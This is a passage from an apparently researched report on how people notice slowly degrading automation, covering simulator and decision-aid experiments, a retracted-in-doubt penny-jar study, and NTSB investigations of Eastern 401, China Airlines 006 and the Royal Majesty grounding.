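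Both results agree with Rouse. The failing engine showed on an instrument. When the autopilot was flying, pilots lost another cue to the failure but could watch that instrument more easily. Ice had no gauge of its own, so with the autopilot on, the only early sign was the control column moving slowly forward. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed nothing until the column had reached its limit and the nose began to rise.

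Resting their hands on the controls seems to have helped the pilots notice the problem. Thirteen did so while the autopilot flew through the ice, and 11 of them noticed the problem before the nose rose, compared with only one of the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who touched the controls may have been more careful in other ways too. But the result suggests that a pilot supervising the autopilot can keep some of the cues of manual flight if the controls move with the autopilot, which is not the case in every aircraft.

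Van den Eijkel did not test a sudden version of either failure, so the experiment cannot show whether automation delays the detection of slow failures more than sudden ones. It does show that manual control does not always improve the detection of slow failures, and that the information pilots get from the displays and controls can matter more than whether they are flying manually.

### More automation and worse failures

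*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to examine how performance depends on the degree of automation. A system with a low degree might only highlight information, while one with a high degree chooses an action or carries it out. More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This harm was greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do.

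Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no such trade-off among trained operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, and questioned whether it applies to real workplaces. Experienced operators working in a team have more knowledge and more sources of information than a student working alone on a simplified task.

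In a recent air traffic control experiment with 192 people, some had software that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict but left people to resolve the conflict themselves. Others had software that resolved conflicts for them, and others had both. The automation failed once. When only the resolving software failed, people who still had working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had never had them, and their rate of missing the failure was 8 percentage points lower.

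When the highlighting failed as well, people missed the failure 15 points more often than those who had only the resolving software. People who had only the highlights did worst, missing it 42 points more often than the same comparison group, although their automation did less for them. They had apparently relied on the highlights to tell them where to look. How much the automation does may therefore matter less than whether its failure removes the cue people use to find problems.

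These studies usually treat a failure as a discrete event, such as a wrong recommendation or a conflict that the software does not handle. Onnasch and colleagues compared degrees of automation rather than how quickly failures developed, so their result does not show that highly automated systems make slow drift harder to notice. Software that gradually missed more conflicts might never produce one striking failure, so a controller would have to track its record over many decisions to notice that misses were becoming more common.

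## Experiments on judging a source that slowly gets worse

When a decision aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, most of its answers are still right, and its errors look the same as before. Users have no pointer to watch or pictures to compare. The only sign is that errors come a little more often, so to notice the decline, users have to keep some kind of record of scattered mistakes.

### Small losses of accuracy

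Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed their own experiment to find how far an aid's accuracy must fall before people report it. Sixty people looked for scratches on smartphone screens with an automated aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. Each scenario began with at least 60 training trials, in which participants learned how accurate the aid was. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without any announcement. Participants checked every output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which combined the three accuracy conditions, the two starting levels and two kinds of error (false alarms and missed scratches).

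The reanalysis describes reports in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a report divided by the chance of no report. For a loss of L points, the log-odds that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials were:

- −0.788 + 0.312L for an aid that started at 75%
- −2.359 + 0.514L for an aid that started at 90%

The chance of a report is 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at a loss of 2.5 points from 75% and 4.6 points from 90%. Tan and colleagues call these losses the detection thresholds. The same formulas give the chance of a report at each loss in the experiment.

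| Loss of accuracy | Chance of a report, starting at 75% | Chance of a report, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The first row shows how often people reported a failure in an aid that had not changed. These figures are for a typical participant, and people differed widely. With a steady 75% aid, someone one standard deviation more inclined than typical to report a failure had a 75% chance of doing so, while someone one standard deviation less inclined had a 6% chance. Averaged over everyone, the model's estimated rate of false reports is about 38% for the 75% aid and 18% for the 90% aid.

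The threshold is therefore lower for the 75% aid partly because its users were more ready to report a failure. They had a 31% chance of reporting one when there was none, so a small loss was enough to raise the chance of a report to 50%. Relative to each aid's rate of false reports, however, a loss had more effect with the 90% aid. Tripling the odds of a report took a loss of only 2.1 points from 90%, compared with 3.5 points from 75%. This makes sense because a loss of 5 points increases the number of errors by half when the aid starts at 90%, but by only a fifth when it starts at 75%.

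Tan and colleagues suggest that a very reliable aid creates a strong expectation, so people dismiss its first extra errors as bad luck. Chance could explain some of the difference without any change in attitude. In 20 trials, an aid that is 75% reliable makes about five errors, give or take two, and seven or eight errors can easily look like a decline. An aid that is 90% reliable makes about two, give or take one, so its chance errors are less likely to be mistaken for a decline.

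The thresholds fell as the trials went on. After 20 trials they were 18 points for the 75% aid and 16 for the 90% aid, well beyond the largest loss anyone experienced. After 60 trials they were 6.4 and 7.1. Tan and colleagues conclude that the longer people monitor an aid, the less degradation they need to report a failure. But part of the fall comes from how the researchers counted reports. Each report stayed on the record, so the total could only rise, even for aids that had not degraded. For the steady 75% aid, the chance of a false report grew from 2% after 20 trials to 31% after 100.

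Participants caught 68% of 5-point losses from 75% and 55% of those from 90%. If the errors fell at random, someone who knew the original error rate and counted every error for 100 trials would have caught about 73% and 57%, using a cutoff that produced as many false reports as the participants made. On that assumption, people missed so many 5-point losses mainly because 100 outputs hold too little evidence. The ideal observer described earlier would need about 245 outputs to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, even with a lenient threshold. If every scenario instead contained a fixed number of errors, a careful counter could have done far better than the participants.

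Conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants checked every output and knew they were looking for a decline, and two-thirds of the scenarios contained a real one.

Tan and colleagues varied the size of the loss but not how fast it set in, so the experiment does not test whether gradual losses are harder to notice. It does suggest that speed matters less obviously here than on a dial. Over 100 outputs, a sudden loss of 5 points adds about five errors, and a loss that grows steadily from zero to 5 points adds two or three. Chance alone typically moves the count by three errors for an aid that is 90% accurate and by four for one that is 75% accurate. A small sudden loss therefore produces no visible jump, and the first few dozen outputs after it look much like those at the start of a slow decline.

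### Estimates that trail behind

People might know roughly how reliable a source is without ever deciding that it has failed. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) therefore asked students to estimate the automation's reliability after every output. The students classified vessels on a map display, saw what the automation recommended, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. They then moved a slider to show how likely the automation was to be right about the next vessel.

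In one experiment, the automation's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. In the other, it started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, and then went back to 90%. Nobody told the students when the accuracy changed.

The students' estimates of the automation's accuracy moved in the right direction but lagged behind its true accuracy and did not fully catch up. The most recent output had a large effect, so a single error could lower an estimate sharply. After a bad spell, students kept giving lower estimates even once the automation had recovered. They tended to accept its advice when they thought it was better than they were, but their acceptance matched their estimates less closely after a bad spell.

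The moving baseline described earlier explains much of this behaviour if a correct output counts as a reading of 1 and an error as 0. The more the estimate moves toward each result, the faster it responds to change, but the more it also jumps with every error.

The version that fitted best has two such estimates, a slow one and a fast one. The person normally relies on the slow estimate and switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. Of eight rules fitted to the judgements of 240 students in these experiments and an earlier one, this version did best in seven of eight conditions. However, between 7% and 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one rule, depending on the condition, were best described by an estimate that never changed. These students were especially common when accuracy fell only from 90% to 70%.

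If people learn at two speeds, sudden and slow declines should affect them differently. A sudden large fall opens a gap between the fast estimate and the slow one, and that gap is the cue to learn faster. A slow decline lowers both estimates together and gives that cue only when errors happen to cluster. Every change in these experiments was sudden, so they did not test this prediction.

A person's estimate of a source's accuracy can update slowly and still be nearly right. If the estimate moves 5% of the way toward each new result, and accuracy falls by a tenth of a point per output, the estimate lags the true accuracy by about 2 points on average. After 200 outputs the source has lost 20 points of accuracy, and the person has a fair idea of how accurate it is now but may not realize that it has changed. A supervisor who has to stop using the source once its accuracy drops below 80% might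 do so only a little late, but one who has to report any change from last month might never report it.

### Deciding after a handful of results

Estimates lag partly because each output gives so little information, and people could make up for that by waiting for more outputs. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people did not wait long. Twenty students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The robot was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Students pressed a button when they felt they knew how reliable it was, and after that its accuracy might be higher, lower or the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they felt confident about the new level. They could also answer that nothing had changed.

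Students settled on an answer after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition. They correctly identified the direction of a 50-point change in accuracy 67% of the time and of a 25-point change 48% of the time. When accuracy had not changed, they were right 36% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

Furuya and colleagues call the time to the first of these presses "detection time". The median was 15.4 seconds when accuracy fell, 16.4 seconds when it rose and 16.3 seconds when it stayed the same. Students took about as long to decide when accuracy had not changed, and the size of a change made no clear difference either. The times appear to measure how long people were willing to watch before they answered. Any study of detection times for a source like this needs trials without a change, because researchers may otherwise mistake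 impatience for quick detection.

The students also did worse than a simple counting rule would have. When accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, somebody who looked for at least four successes in six attempts would have noticed the improvement 83% of the time, but students noticed it half the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students, because the rule depends on knowing that the robot started at exactly 50%, which they had to work out by watching. Students who watched for longer were more often right.

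Such quick judgements depend on which results people see. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 images that an AI system had classified for military security or for social media moderation. For most of them, the system made one mistake, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, even though the number of mistakes was the same. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust by making a sequence end well. One mistake in 14 cannot reveal a decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice one. But a supervisor's opinion is a less reliable guide than a count of mistakes if it depends on the order of results.

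### Inflated estimates that grow in small steps

In all these experiments, participants could see which outputs were wrong or were eventually told. Supervisors often have to decide for themselves whether work is acceptable, and their standard may shift with the work. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tried to test this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, using photographs of a jar of pennies. Their results appeared to show a large effect of gradual change, but a later replication did not confirm them.

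Participants first looked at 16 pictures of a jar of money and guessed how much was in it each time. They then acted as approvers and saw 16 more pictures, each with an estimate that might have come from another participant. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10.

For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 also in the eleventh. Both groups then saw identical estimates through round 16. The inflation reached the same final size at the same time in both groups and differed only in its path, a control that the simulator experiments lacked.

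In most of Gino and Bazerman's four studies, approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a 10% chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the check found the estimate too far off. The approval percentages are for the $14 estimates, from round 11 on.

| Study | People | Approvers' pay | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
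| 2 | 74 | 4% of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | 4% of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

People who approved a $14 estimate may have known it was too high, because approval earned them 56 cents and the risk of a penalty cost them only 50 cents on average. The third and fourth studies were designed to remove this incentive. A fixed fee eliminated the reward for approving, and the $1 payment made false approvals costly. Approvals fell in both cases, but the difference between gradual and sudden inflation remained.

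The second study tested whether people's beliefs had changed. After round 12, participants went back to guessing the contents of the jar, and earned money only if they came within 10% of the truth. Their average guess was $11.14 after gradual inflation and $10.23 after a sudden jump. The slow rise had apparently shifted their sense of what $10 in pennies looks like, but by much less than the $4 of inflation. An estimate of $14 is still about 26% above $11.14, so this shift cannot by itself explain why so many people signed.

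Gino and Bazerman proposed that people use past behaviour as a benchmark, and so accept anything that differs only slightly from what they accepted before. They also argued that this happens partly without awareness, citing two results from the third study. People in the gradual group decided faster than people in the sudden group (5.6 seconds compared with 7.4). They also completed word fragments such as "C H _ _ _" with fewer words related to misconduct, such as "cheat" (0.96 on average, compared with 1.34). Both results are indirect evidence. People might decide quickly because they have stopped caring about the estimates, and a sudden jump could bring cheating to mind without making the size of the jump easier to judge.

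None of these explanations accounts well for the jump in the gradual group's approvals in the first study, from 26% of estimates in round 11 to 61% in round 12, though the two estimates differed by only a cent. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may become less sensitive to repeated violations. That might explain the sudden group's rise from 3% to 24%, but the gradual group had already been seeing inflated estimates for nine rounds.

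### The failed replication

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino document the origin of their data, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original result. According to his answers on the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had access to the raw data.

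There are also wider doubts about Gino's research. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* was the first of four blog posts presenting evidence of fraud in studies she co-authored, and Harvard University dismissed her in May 2025. Gino has denied wrongdoing. *Clusterfake* concerns a 2012 paper about honesty pledges, not the penny jars. A failed replication also does not show that the original data were false. But all four penny-jar studies depend on data that her co-author could not check, so their agreement adds little evidence. The percentages in the table are best treated as what the paper reported, not as estimates of a real effect.

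Research on people's own dishonesty cannot fill the gap because it examines what people allow themselves to do, not whether a supervisor would notice a slow change in someone else's work. Somebody can slide into cheating while fully aware of it. The research also has conflicting results. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments in which people cheated at double the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and grew. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) likewise found, across six experiments, that gradual change made it easier to slide into continuous cheating. But four experiments reported by Jacobs in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* contradict the idea of a gradual slide into corruption.

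### Checking people and watching machines

The penny-jar experiment is still the closest test of slow drift in standards or values, even though its results did not hold up. The approvers had to judge whether estimates were accurate to within 10%, but they could not measure the money in the jar. They relied on their own sense of how much it contained, which the estimates they were judging could change. By contrast, a pilot can compare an altimeter with the assigned altitude, and Tan's participants could check whether a screen was really scratched. The approvers' difficulty arises whenever the standard is a matter of judgement, such as how cautious a piece of advice should be or how far a summary may depart from its source.

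Approvers also committed themselves by signing for the estimates they accepted. In the gradual condition, the first estimate outside the 10% limit came in round 4, at $11.21 for a jar that held $10.01. Someone who signed for that estimate and the next six would have found it hard to refuse $14 without admitting that the earlier signatures were wrong. A person who reviews a machine's work item by item also has earlier approvals to defend, so in this respect a reviewer is more like the approvers than like a pilot watching a gauge, who has approved nothing before the reading looks wrong.

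In other respects the experiment differs greatly from supervising machines. Approvers thought the estimates might come from people who could make money by exaggerating, which gave them a reason for suspicion that a faulty instrument would not. Most approvers also made money by ignoring exaggeration. They had to judge every estimate, so they could not miss one because their attention was elsewhere, and the decline took ten rounds instead of weeks or months.

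The paper also doesn't report when participants first noticed the inflation. It reports approvals only from round 11, and by then the gradual group had seen seven unacceptable estimates and the sudden group none. A participant who refused the $12 estimate in round 6 would have caught the inflation at half its final size, five rounds before anyone in the sudden group could.

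## The accident reports on Eastern 401 and China Airlines 006

People in an experiment know that little will happen if they miss a failure, and they rarely have another problem that worries them more. The crews of Eastern 401 in 1972 and China Airlines 006 in 1985, however, were each busy with another fault while their aircraft slowly left its path. The flight recorders logged the change second by second, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents.

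These two accidents can show which signs of trouble each crew had and which of them the crew noticed. They aren't evidence of how often crews miss slow failures, because investigators study flights that went wrong.

### Eastern 401: a burned-out light and a slow descent

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that shows the nose gear is locked in place did not come on. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) found nothing wrong with the aircraft except two burned-out bulbs in that light. The crew could not tell this from the cockpit, so they broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark Everglades under a clear, moonless sky. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot.

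The first officer pulled out the light's lens assembly, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the flight engineer below the cockpit floor to check the gear through an optical sight, but the engineer saw only darkness. At night the sight worked only with a lamp in the wheel well turned on, and the lamp's switch was in the cockpit.

The autopilot could hold an altitude, but a push or pull of 15 to 20 pounds on the control column switched off that function. The autopilot stayed on and kept the nose at a steady angle, but it no longer corrected the altitude. Its lever did not move, and the only signs of the change were a light going out on the panel below the windscreen and the letters "ALT" disappearing from a display in front of each pilot.

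The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column while turning to speak to the flight engineer. These were the main events of the next five minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:37:24 | A slight downward jolt, after which the aircraft sinks at 200 feet a minute |
| 23:37:48 | The controller asks for a left turn |
| About 23:37:54 | A pilot raises the nose slightly after a loss of 100 feet |
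| 23:39:32 | Someone reduces power on two of the three engines, and a second descent begins |
| 23:40:38 | A half-second chime sounds at 1,750 feet, 250 feet below the selected altitude |
| Just before 23:41:40 | The controller sees a reading of 900 feet |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground in a left turn |

The pilots probably reduced power on purpose, because the aircraft was flying faster than the 160 to 170 knots they wanted. The autopilot's altitude hold would have adjusted the nose to keep the aircraft level, but it was not working, so the reduction in power caused a descent. The aircraft lost no more than 250 feet in the first 66 seconds, another 850 feet in the following minute, and the last 900 feet in less than 40 seconds.

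The NTSB counted 94 passengers and 5 crew members killed in the crash, out of 176 people aboard. Two more people died of their injuries over a week later, but the NTSB classed those injuries as nonfatal under the reporting rules of the time. Some later summaries give different figures. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an online case study, opens with 112 deaths and then gives the NTSB's figures a few lines later.

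### Why the Eastern crew missed the descent

The descent was easy to see on the instruments. Both pilots had working altimeters and knew the altimeters should read 2,000 feet. From the second minute of the descent onward, anyone who looked would have seen the error without having to remember an earlier reading or sense a gradual trend.

The Eastern 401 pilots had already corrected a similar slow descent after about 30 seconds. By then the controller had asked for a turn, and the first officer had to look at the autopilot's controls to set the new heading. During the second descent, nothing prompted either pilot to look back at the panel, and it continued for more than two and a half minutes before anyone mentioned it. The two descents began at about the same rate, so the pilots probably caught the first one sooner because the turn gave the first officer a reason to look.

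The pilot who corrected the first loss of altitude seems not to have asked why it happened. Altitude hold was already off, but nobody switched it back on. The crew also had a reason to trust the autopilot, because it was still steering the headings they selected.

The NTSB suggested that whoever reduced the power was probably looking only at the airspeed indicator. If so, at least one pilot checked an instrument during the last minutes, but only the one he thought he was responsible for, and he left the altitude to the autopilot.

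The crew, absorbed in a jammed lens, also missed sudden signals. When altitude hold was released, a light went out and the aircraft dropped with a jolt of about 4% of gravity, which an attentive person might have felt. Later the chime sounded, but nobody on the cockpit recording mentioned it, and nobody changed the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the chime, although the recording shows only that they did not respond to it.

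Normally, an amber light would have started flashing with the chime and continued after it. Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed that light below 2,500 feet above the ground, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* (1973). The half-second chime was therefore the only altitude alert until the radio altimeter began beeping two seconds before impact. A pilot who missed the chime could still have seen a flashing light at any time in the next minute and a half.

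The slowness of the descent still mattered, because the pilots would probably have felt a steep dive, or at least heard the change, even while focused on the lens. A gentle descent in darkness removed those cues and left only the instruments, which nobody was reading. Eastern 401 is therefore consistent with the simple claim that people notice gradual failures later. It doesn't support the stronger claim, because there is no sign that anyone looked at the altimeter and missed the change.

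The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Eastern 401 crash was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. It found that the landing gear light had distracted the crew and that the captain had not made sure one pilot was always watching the aircraft's progress.

The NTSB also considered whether a brain tumour found at the captain's autopsy had narrowed his peripheral vision, which could have kept him from seeing the altimeter move while he watched the first officer work. It rejected this explanation because his family, friends and fellow pilots had noticed no problems with his vision. That was weak evidence, because an expert had testified that such tumours grow slowly enough for people to adapt, so that neither they nor their associates notice. Even so, a captain with perfect eyesight could have missed an altimeter he was not looking at, and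 the first officer did not notice the change on his own altimeter either.

### The controller who saw 900 feet

A radar controller in Miami saw the deviation more than half a minute before impact. His display showed 900 feet for an aircraft he had assigned to 2,000. He called the crew and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" They said they wanted to turn back, and he gave them a heading.

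The controller later testified that he had called because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace, and that he had no doubt about its safety. The altitude readout was fairly new and could show false values for up to three sweeps of the radar. He was also handling five other flights, and the crew's prompt reply seemed to confirm that all was well.

The controller had noticed the 1,100-foot altitude error but attributed it to a display fault, and he needed a second or third radar sweep to rule that fault out. Even a large, easily seen deviation is easy to dismiss when the display has shown large false ones before. If he had asked the crew for their altitude, they might have had about 30 seconds to respond.

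The NTSB asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers who notice marked altitude deviations, and urged it to speed up rules on ground-proximity warning devices. Earlier in the investigation, it had recommended putting the switch for the wheel-well lamp next to the sight, adding a sign explaining how the sight works, and letting the amber light flash at any altitude. According to the FAA, Eastern apparently had to change the amber light, and a design change added a switch near the sight. After another crash in 1974, Congress required ground-proximity warnings on US airliners. Airlines later began training crews to divide their duties so that one pilot keeps flying while others deal with a fault.

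### China Airlines 006: a wheel that kept turning

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. Turbulence made the airspeed vary, and the automatic speed control moved the throttles back and then forward again. At about 10:11:10 three engines sped up, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, did not.

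The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traced this to wear of about four thousandths of an inch in the engine's fuel control. The engine received slightly too little fuel to accelerate, and it was probably supplying most of the cabin's air. It stayed near idle for a minute and a half, then went out at about 10:12:42.

With more thrust on the left than on the right, the nose swings to the right and the right wing drops. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder on the tail. The 747's autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, by up to about 22 degrees, which moves surfaces on the wings to roll the aircraft left.

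The autopilot's correction kept the aircraft nearly level, but it also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag. The aircraft was already 4,000 feet too high to cruise efficiently on three engines, and it slowed down. Wing surfaces have less effect at lower speeds, so the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to get the same result. The correction hid the imbalance from the crew while making the loss of speed worse.

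| Time | Wheel turned left | Bank | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | About 0° | About level | 251 |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left | About 250 |
| 10:13:05 | 20° | 3° left | 243 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the limit | About 3° left | Not reported |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° | Level | Not reported |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° | 23° right | 225 |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right | 221 |

The heading also gave little warning. It changed by about 4 degrees in the three minutes before 10:14, then by about 50 more in the next 50 seconds.

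The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the thrust became uneven, to lower the nose and regain speed. He apparently did not know how steeply the aircraft was banked. The 747 rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. It came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet, where the captain saw the horizon and began to regain control. The fall tore off large parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. Two of the 274 people aboard had serious injuries.

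### What the China Airlines crew noticed

The crew quickly saw that the fourth engine was not responding. They also noticed that the airspeed was falling, although it fell by only roughly a knot every four or five seconds. Nobody mentioned the control wheel, which the autopilot turned from 7 to 20 degrees in about half a minute.

China Airlines 006 provides a clearer contrast than Eastern 401, where distraction hid almost everything. The airspeed and the position of the control wheel both changed gradually at the same time, and the same crew noticed the first change but missed the second, so slow onset cannot explain the difference. The airspeed had a target of about 254 knots and a dial that the captain was watching closely, whereas he did not regularly scan the wheel, according to the NTSB.

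The wheel had an obvious normal position, since it should be centred in steady level flight. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots who had an engine failure with the autopilot on were to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot and finish trimming. The captain had practised engine failures or shutdowns on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, but had never had one in the air.

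This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* adds that the pilots wrongly believed that the autopilot controlled the rudder. The NTSB wrote only that the captain should have known it did not. If he believed it did, he would have expected the autopilot to correct the imbalance with the rudder, and he had no reason to look at the wheel. The Eastern crew also did not know how light a touch could change the aircraft's pitch in the mode that their autopilot had slipped into. Their airline did not allow them to fly in that mode.

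Masking accounts for only the first two and a half minutes. After 10:13:43 the autopilot could turn the wheel no further, and the bank began to show on the attitude indicator. The aircraft rolled through 26 degrees in the next 50 seconds, too slowly for people to feel reliably. But the attitude indicator, which has a horizon line and is right beside the airspeed indicator, was working. Beringer and Harris's pilots faced a roll about twice as fast, and those who disconnected the autopilot at once did so at about 12 degrees of bank. The captain of the 747 had still not noticed the bank when it passed 45 degrees, because his attention was fixed on the airspeed.

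The wheel would have given the earliest warning. A pilot who noticed at 10:13:05 that it was at 20 degrees would have had 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and nearly a minute and a half before the bank reached 23 degrees. By the time the attitude indicator showed an obvious bank to the right, the autopilot could do nothing more, and the roll was speeding up.

The same engine had failed to respond on two other flights in the previous four days, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet. Both crews descended to 30,000 feet or below, restarted it, and reached their destinations. The NTSB concluded that the accident crew had had more than enough time. Only one of the three similar failures ended in a loss of control, so an accident can be a misleading guide to what usually happens. There is no record of whether the earlier crews noticed the wheel turning or descended before it mattered.

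### Would flying by hand have revealed it?

The NTSB thought the captain of China Airlines 006 would probably have noticed the developing problem if he had disconnected the autopilot when the engine trouble began. He would have had to turn the wheel himself to keep the wings level, and he would have felt the correction growing. The NTSB therefore named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause, alongside the captain's preoccupation with the fault and his failure to monitor the instruments.

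The experiments on manual control support this only in part. The NTSB cited Kessel and Wickens, who found a benefit, but van den Eijkel's pilots noticed a failing engine no sooner when they flew by hand. The crew of China Airlines 006, however, already knew about the engine. They did not know how much control was left, which the captain might have felt in the force needed to hold the wheel if he had been flying by hand.

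The NTSB acknowledged that flying by hand would have been harder than monitoring the autopilot and would have taken more of the captain's time and attention. He would therefore have had to leave the engine to others. China Airlines managers told investigators that he could have done so, because the first officer and flight engineer were able to handle the restart while he concentrated on flying.

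A less demanding option was to rest a hand on the controls, as van den Eijkel's more successful pilots did in ice. The 747's wheel turned as the autopilot worked, so the captain could have felt it move away from centre without taking over. This would have been a reasonable precaution for the few minutes after an engine failure, though nobody could be expected to do it for ten hours.

The 747's autopilot masked the imbalance but could not correct it. Norman, who blamed poor feedback, argued that automation should be either less intelligent or more so, and either change would have helped here. A simpler autopilot that could turn the wheel only 10 degrees would have let the wings tip about a minute earlier, when the aircraft was flying faster and was easier to control. A more capable one could have used the rudder, or warned the crew that it was close to its limit.

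### Fatigue and disorientation

When the 747 went out of control, it was 02:14 in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. He had been on duty for about 11 hours. During the flight he had taken a five-hour break and slept for about two hours in a bunk behind the cockpit.

The NTSB accepted that fatigue, boredom and monotony could have affected the captain but decided that the evidence did not show that they had. It noted that he was alert to the situation as it developed, and that the first officer, who had had the shortest break, warned him about both the falling airspeed and the bank.

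*Case Study China Airlines 006*, on the aviation website Code7700, questions that decision. It argues that, without jet lag, two experienced pilots would be unlikely to neglect the rudder, miss the roll and then distrust three independent attitude indicators. The objection has some force, because the captain's attention to airspeed does not rule out fatigue. A tired person can be fully alert to one instrument and still neglect the one beside it. But the accident does not establish fatigue as a cause either. The Eastern crew neglected their instruments in much the same way, although they had been off duty for 14 hours before their shift and had been flying for only a little over two hours.

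The pilots became disoriented later, when the captain disconnected the autopilot and saw the horizon line on his attitude indicator swing to vertical. The first officer's indicator and the standby showed the same thing. The pilots concluded that the instruments had failed, but the NTSB found this inconsistent with the evidence. In cloud, with no visible horizon, the captain turned the control wheel as far as 59 degrees to the right, which probably made the roll worse. The flight engineer also thought the three good engines had failed, but they were only near idle.

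This confusion cannot explain why the crew noticed the roll so late, because the confusion began after the autopilot was off. The slow roll may instead have helped to cause it. The early part of the roll was too gentle to feel, so when an instrument suddenly showed a steep bank, it looked broken to the pilots. Pilots who feel a sharp roll have a reason to believe such a reading. If so, the slow onset did more harm by making the pilots doubt a correct instrument than by delaying their detection of the roll.

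The NTSB issued no new recommendations after this accident. It urged the FAA to finish a programme it had already recommended, which would train captains to use their crews' knowledge and skills. On fatigue, it preferred to wait for studies that NASA was carrying out. It did not ask manufacturers to show pilots how much of an autopilot's control range was in use.

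## Other accidents, slow and sudden

In three later accidents, as in Eastern 401 and China Airlines 006, a problem grew slowly while the crew relied on the automation. Investigators worked out when each problem began, what the crew could have noticed and what finally alerted them.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. At 12:52 the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and after a brief recovery the GPS positions stopped for good at about 13:12. At 22:25 the next day the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) says that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though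 the times it lists give about 33½. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. It no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour on average. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

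The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead-reckoning position. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data, the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so this check wasn't independent of the fault either.

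The officers had noticed earlier GPS failures. When the signal briefly degraded, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. These sudden errors were easier to notice than the slow one on the same ship, as the simple claim predicts. But the alarm could explain the difference, and the NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver's screen.

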